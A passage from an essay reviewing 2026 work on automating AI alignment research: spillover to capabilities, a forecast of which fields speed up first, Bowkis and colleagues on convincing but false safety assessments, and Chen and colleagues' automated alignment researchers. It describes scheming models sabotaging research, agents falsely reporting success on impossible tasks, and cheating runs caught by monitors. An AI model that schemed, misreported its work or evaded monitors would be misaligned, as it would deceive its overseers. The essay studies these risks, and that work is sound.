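The contributors answered people who would rather wait for better models by saying that automation would probably not arrive all at once, so improvements made now would stay useful. They did accept some waiting, since a researcher could complete ten small projects in six months and then a large one in two more with better agents, instead of spending seven months on the large one alone. Coordinal's experience suggests this reply holds better for some tools than others. General software for organising agents became obsolete within months. Knowledge about how a small interpretability library works should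 stay useful longer, because AI companies have less reason to collect it.

### Would these tools speed up capabilities research?

Anything that helps an agent do safety research might also help it do capabilities research. The contributors to the SPAR list considered this risk low. They argued that agents already knew PyTorch well, so better documentation would help capabilities researchers little, while guides would reduce a disadvantage that safety researchers faced. They added that a shortage of computing power may hold AI companies back more than it does safety researchers, in which case extra help with coding would help the companies less.

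This answer is convincing for a guide to an interpretability library. It is less convincing for a sandbox that lets agents test hundreds of designs, since someone could use the same structure to search for more capable models, and it hardly applies to a complete automated researcher. So Coordinal Research planned to keep its core system private, give access only to alignment researchers it had vetted, and publish only the results.

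The same worry came up about Resolution in a forum exchange involving Dylan Bowman, who works on evaluations at Apollo Research. One participant worried that Resolution's plan would greatly advance capabilities, because an automated alignment researcher and an automated capabilities researcher are such similar goals. Another replied by asking whether interpretability research wouldn't increase capabilities in the same way.

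The reply shows that anyone who supports interpretability already accepts some spillover, but not that automating safety work would cause a similar amount. An interpretability finding does harm only if it is useful for capabilities, whereas an agent that designs and runs good alignment experiments could probably run many capabilities experiments with few changes.

Resolution's plan reduces the risk in some ways. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, but only after reviewing whether a result could be misused, and it rules out large training runs. It also wants to combine proofs with experiments, so that each can expose false progress in the other, and much of the theory involved would be specific to alignment. But it hopes to share its automation infrastructure with related organisations, and the everyday parts, such as prompts, workflows and tools for having one model check another,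 are useful for almost any research. Its founders aren't confident that automation will work in time. They expect some mistakes to be very hard to catch, a problem that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues examine in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

Another answer to the spillover worry is that AI companies are automating their own research as fast as they can, so outside tools would add little. This is plausible for a small start-up such as Coordinal, but less so for a well-funded organisation that succeeds at something the companies haven't managed, as Resolution hopes to do.

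### A forecast of which research will speed up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is the most detailed attempt to predict whether AI will speed up capabilities or alignment research first. It ranks fields by when AI will make them progress ten times as fast as they do today, but gives no dates. Two hypothetical futures show why the order matters. In one, capabilities research speeds up tenfold in 2030 and alignment research follows in 2032. In the other, alignment research speeds up first, and researchers solve key safety problems before anyone builds the systems that would make them urgent.

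The forecaster scored five safety fields and five capabilities fields from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that AI should speed up more easily. Each factor has a weight, and a field's result is its weighted average:

$$A=\frac{\sum_f w_f\,r_f}{\sum_f w_f}$$

Here *r* is the field's rating on factor *f* and *w* is the factor's weight. The weights add up to 8.6. The safety fields average 5.21 and the capabilities fields 6.45, a gap of 1.24. Averaging the published ratings within each group shows where the gap comes from:

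| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
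| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |

Feedback is the largest factor in favour of capabilities. If the two groups had equally good feedback, the gap would shrink to 0.06. Safety work depends less on computing power, so extra AI labour should help it more, which offsets almost all of the feedback advantage.

Scores vary a lot within each group. Agent scaffolding and training efficiency score highest, at 7.35 and 7.09, and alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04. But AI control, interpretability and evaluations of dangerous capabilities all score above improvements to pre-training, the initial and most expensive phase of a model's training.

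These results rest on judgement. The forecaster spent about a week on the project, skimmed a sample of papers, and read AI-written reports on what researchers in each field do all day. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated every field, and the final ratings combined the forecaster's view with the average of theirs in a ratio of five to three. The weights were also a personal choice, and the post warns that the results are sensitive to them. Which side comes out ahead is fairly robust to one of the most debatable weights, however, since the factor for computing power would have to count more than twice as much before safety took the lead.

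Commenters questioned several of the ratings. One thought the forecast relied too heavily on scheming, since even pessimists accept that human-level AI systems might not scheme. The forecaster had already halved that factor's weight because of this uncertainty. The gap is 0.94 without the factor and 1.51 with its full weight restored, so capabilities lead either way.

The same commenter's point about task length is more serious. Once models can do week-long tasks, the obvious way to test whether a new model is better is to give it week-long tasks, which makes feedback slow. Capabilities researchers would then need faster substitutes. Pre-training already has one, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and work on efficiency doesn't need one because the model's abilities stay the same. Feedback would get worse in post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding. If it became as poor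 there as the safety average, the gap would fall by half, to about 0.62.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* notes that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, whereas judgements of alignment depend on fallible people. The commenter adds that capabilities researchers can recover from a failure and try again, but alignment researchers may not be able to.

Another comment was that some safety work needs quantity more than quality. For example, thousands of samples of an AI planting a back door in code would be useful for control research even if they would only fool amateurs. The forecaster agreed, but didn't add this factor to the model and thought it wouldn't change the conclusion. A further comment was that the ratings assume capabilities research needs little taste or creativity, although inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language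 models, took a lot of both. The forecaster conceded that the forecast would be much less relevant if human-level AI came through a new paradigm.

Despite the ranking, the forecaster backed Hobbhahn's proposal to build research pipelines now, because the ratings describe the current state of each field, which people can change. Safety researchers could create more problems with measurable answers, for example by building models with known flaws or simulated contests between attackers and defenders. They could also publish failed experiments to give AI more to learn from. Companies could use each new model only for safety research for its first month. The forecaster was most enthusiastic about people building automation tools for safety, since the attempt would reveal problems that others could work on. The forecaster expected the benefit to safety to exceed the considerable risk of helping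 capabilities.

In the model, raising every safety field's feedback score by one point would close the gap by 0.29. Closing it entirely through feedback would require raising the safety average from 3.43 to about 7.7, slightly above the current score for capabilities research. Alignment theory, which scores 1.38, is unlikely to rise that far. But safety research can be useful without overtaking capabilities research in every field, and the two highest-scoring safety fields, dangerous-capability evaluations and control, largely overlap with the evaluations and monitoring that Hobbhahn wanted to automate first.

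## What the experiments and warnings of 2026 showed

The forecaster hoped to speed up safety research by giving it more problems with measurable answers. This approach is limited by how much of the work is hard to measure. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that a great deal of it is, and that automating this part could end in disaster even if no AI system is scheming.

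### Convincing research with hidden errors

They consider the same chain that Hobbhahn relies on, in which system N helps make system N+1 safe. At each step, people and agents collect evidence and turn it into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that system, and it helps assess its successor.

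Bowkis and colleagues worry that a persuasive but false assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system they believe is safe. They set aside two other ways the chain could break. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to align the next system, in which case people would at least know they had failed.

They expect such errors on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People reliably recognise a bus in a picture, for example, though nobody can say exactly what makes a picture show one. They are much less reliable at deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a far more capable one. Alignment research involves many such decisions, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. Even in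 routine work, an agent that red-teams a model has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees.

An assessment can be false in two ways. Individual results may be wrong, because an agent trained on flawed human judgements learns the flaws, and the people reviewing its work tend to share them. Or every result may be right within its stated uncertainty, but somebody combines them wrongly. In one hypothetical case, ten papers each suggest that the next system isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, so an error in that theory would undermine them all.

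Some invented numbers, which are not from the paper, show how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. It passes ten tests. A harmless model always passes, and a scheming one passes any given test half the time. If *x* is the chance that a scheming model passes all ten, the probability that this model is scheming is now

$$\frac{0.2\,x}{0.2\,x+0.8}$$

With independent tests, *x* is 1/1,024 and the risk falls to about 1 in 4,100. Suppose instead that the tests share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every test, and if it is true, the model passes each test 37.5% of the time. Each individual test is as reliable as before, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, but *x* is now about 0.2 and the risk is 1 in 21. Adding ninety more tests with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 1 in 21.

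Human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues think the mistakes will be harder to spot in AI-written research, mainly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it. Copies of one model probably share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to review. Later, their arguments may become too complicated for people to follow.

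The evidence that agents report false successes is stronger than the evidence that reviewers miss them. The authors cite tests in which GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished 29% of a set of impossible coding tasks, but they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their argument is also less urgent while a mistaken assessment does little damage. Physicists gave up the luminiferous ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments contradicted it. Alignment researchers can still correct their mistakes similarly with today's models, but they may not get the chance with a system that could do catastrophic harm.

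The paper discusses two remedies, neither of which is ready. One is to train agents on an easier task and hope the skill transfers. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so get better at designing new ones. But it would learn only what the existing tests measure, and people could confirm the transfer only if they could already judge the new designs. The other remedy is scalable oversight, which splits a hard judgement into easier parts. Experts may still disagree about some of the parts, and existing methods cannot combine correlated probabilities well. A more immediate suggestion is to have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. This would show which errors get past reviewers, and it fits Hobbhahn's advice to prepare for judging AI research before there is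 too much of it.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) responded to the warning by choosing tasks where benchmarks, rather than human reviewers, determine whether a fix works. Their August study covered ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Earlier that year, Wen and colleagues had also assigned agents to improve a human-designed alignment metric.

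Automated alignment researchers (AARs) are agents that propose, run and score their own alignment experiments. The AARs in this study ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, four "librarian" agents first surveyed the literature, and then five AARs worked in parallel until they stopped making progress or reached 48 hours. In each round, an AAR read the survey and the other AARs' results, picked a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. An AI monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The AAR then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored the result.

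Each failure had between three and five benchmarks for the AARs to improve on. On each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$c=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, meaning the *n*th root of their product:

$$S=(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)^{1/n}$$

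A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.6. One that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third has the same ordinary average but scores zero, because the score is a geometric mean. An AAR therefore couldn't succeed by closing the gap only on the easy benchmarks. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

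The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The team then tested a leading method for each failure on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. It also tested these methods in conversations of up to five turns with the auditing tool Petri, and behaviour improved in almost every case. The Petri result is the most convincing because the team had used the held-out scores to choose which methods to test further, but had not used Petri to choose anything. Variety in the benchmarks seems to have been essential, because AARs working on a single benchmark found nothing that generalised. The team excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which a monitor detected cheating.

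For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison favours the AARs. The humans could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the AAR result is the highest of about 150 noisy scores and so probably overstates how good the method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. On the other four, the AARs needed 8.6 hours. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better than the people tested. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They propose that people build the benchmarks, AARs search for promising methods, and people refine what the AARs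 find. At an estimated $4 an hour for each AAR, running five for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, not counting the GPUs.

The AARs did not need much originality. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the dominant approach in the literature, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Starting from a human researcher's idea also made no difference to their results, based on 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. Hobbhahn had predicted that better execution could improve monitoring with almost no new insights, and the same seems to hold for training against well-measured failures.

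Another experiment resembled his chain from one system to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The 65% score is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had some alignment training. Petri was also both the target and the final test, so there was no independent test like the one in the main study.

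Benchmarks address the worry about wrong results if they measure the right thing. Someone still has to decide whether they do, and judge what ten better scores imply about a model's safety. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make those judgements at this stage of automation, so the two papers are largely compatible. Chen and colleagues also accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and they did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

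Experiments on harder problems may not run as fast. Some failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took a day, five AARs could complete ten in 48 hours, far fewer than the 150 or so behind each result here.

### Longer tasks, and what their length leaves out

Hobbhahn's stages of research automation run from basic help to projects of several months in which AI makes almost all the decisions. Measured only by task length, models have moved through these stages quickly. The best models were below the 4-hour stage when Hobbhahn wrote. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, well past the 8-hour stage. METR, which produced the report, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

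Agents do less well on the work that researchers give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. This suggests a time horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Performance also varied greatly by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models. Hobbhahn expected this unevenness, and checking on a training run is close to the pipeline work he thought AI could do first.

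The commentator Ramez Naam finds an even larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). The task lengths he estimates at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But those estimates are extrapolated from general benchmark scores, so much of the gap could come from the extrapolation and not from METR's measurements.

The length of the time horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human timings. But if the people who set those times were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

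Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early rungs of Hobbhahn's ladder were probably closer together in difficulty than the later ones.

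METR's main measurement would not measure research quality even if it measured task length perfectly, because every task in it comes with a question and a way to check the answer. A researcher also has to find a question worth asking and decide whether the answer means anything.

METR also tested judgement more directly by having models design new AI evaluations, which its staff scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is real progress on the task Hobbhahn had planned in most detail, but it is still far from a group of agents that people could leave to work alone. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

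Training methods probably explain part of the difference. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

At Hobbhahn's 8-hour stage, AI systems have "pretty useful" ideas and don't need people to scope their projects carefully. The systems of late 2026 can work for that long, but they otherwise look more like his 4-hour stage, because their ideas are hit-and-miss and people scope the projects. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) likewise describes the company's "automated research intern" as able to handle some well-defined tasks of a few days if people direct the work.

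### Deciding what to measure

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta and several universities tested what human direction adds when an agent has to create the benchmark itself. They had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build a set of ten tasks for testing research agents and revise it over ten rounds. After each round, Muse Spark and a weaker model attempted the tasks, while AI judges checked that they were valid and possible to solve. The goal was a sound benchmark on which models scored low, since one they already pass reveals little about their limits.

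In one version, the agent had to test whether models can tell if a reply to a peer reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. These are the scores on the best valid version, with lower numbers meaning harder tasks:

| Human direction | Muse Spark | Nemotron (not used in revisions) | Claude Opus 5 (not used in revisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agent chose its own subject | 90 | 80 | 98 |
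| One sentence on what to measure | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed plan and selected sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

A detailed plan helped far more than a single sentence. Advice during the work could also help. When a run on another benchmark stalled, three specific instructions on how to build the tasks lowered Muse Spark's score to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in a copy of the run that continued without them.

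Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in forming the idea. The experiment is small for such a broad conclusion. Only one run had no human direction, and it was on a different subject. The detailed plan also came with selected sources, so it is hard to know which of the two helped more. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

Human ideas made no difference in the study by Chen and colleagues, where people had already chosen the benchmarks, but they made a large difference when the agent had to decide what a good test would be. This suggests a problem for Hobbhahn's plan to have agents build evaluations from a high-level description, because a single sentence of direction, about as much as such a description would give, achieved little on Muse Spark.

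Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, makes this division explicit. The essay, published by the research organisation Forethought, separates the following kinds of work:

- *Empirical research* designs and runs experiments, given some notion of what researchers are aiming for.
- *Conceptual research* improves that notion, and includes the choice of metrics and benchmarks.
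- *Direct alignment work* makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

Cotton-Barratt sees little need to hurry the automation of empirical safety research, because it requires nearly the same abilities as automated capabilities research and the two will probably arrive together. Work that complements automated empirical research becomes more valuable, above all specifying more carefully which metrics AI researchers should try to improve. Conceptual research lacks a clear signal of progress, so people would have to prepare for its automation by collecting training data and building benchmarks.

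If this is right, Hobbhahn's metrics are a better investment than general tools for running experiments. The objection is weaker against pipelines built for a particular safety task, since capabilities researchers have little reason to build those. The experiment in which Sonnet 5 trained Opus 4.8 also shows that direct alignment work can begin before anyone has automated the conceptual part, as long as people supply the measure.

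Apollo Research has also moved towards questions that evaluations alone can't answer. In January, its paper *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) asked which causes of scheming larger-scale training would reduce and which it would make worse. By May, Apollo had put such questions ahead of evaluations in its scheming research. It now asks whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. One current project looks at whether misalignment gets worse as models train on longer tasks. Evaluations still help researchers in this work tell patterns that recur across models from the quirks of a single one.

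The change is not a retraction of Hobbhahn's argument. Apollo's reason concerned what evaluations can reveal about future models, not whether AI can build those evaluations, and Hobbhahn had called for $100 million grants to automate safety work only a month earlier. The change does affect which safety work would be most useful to automate. Agents could train many versions of a model and record how each one misbehaves. Using those records to predict what a more capable model will do is much harder to delegate, because nobody can check the prediction until that model exists.
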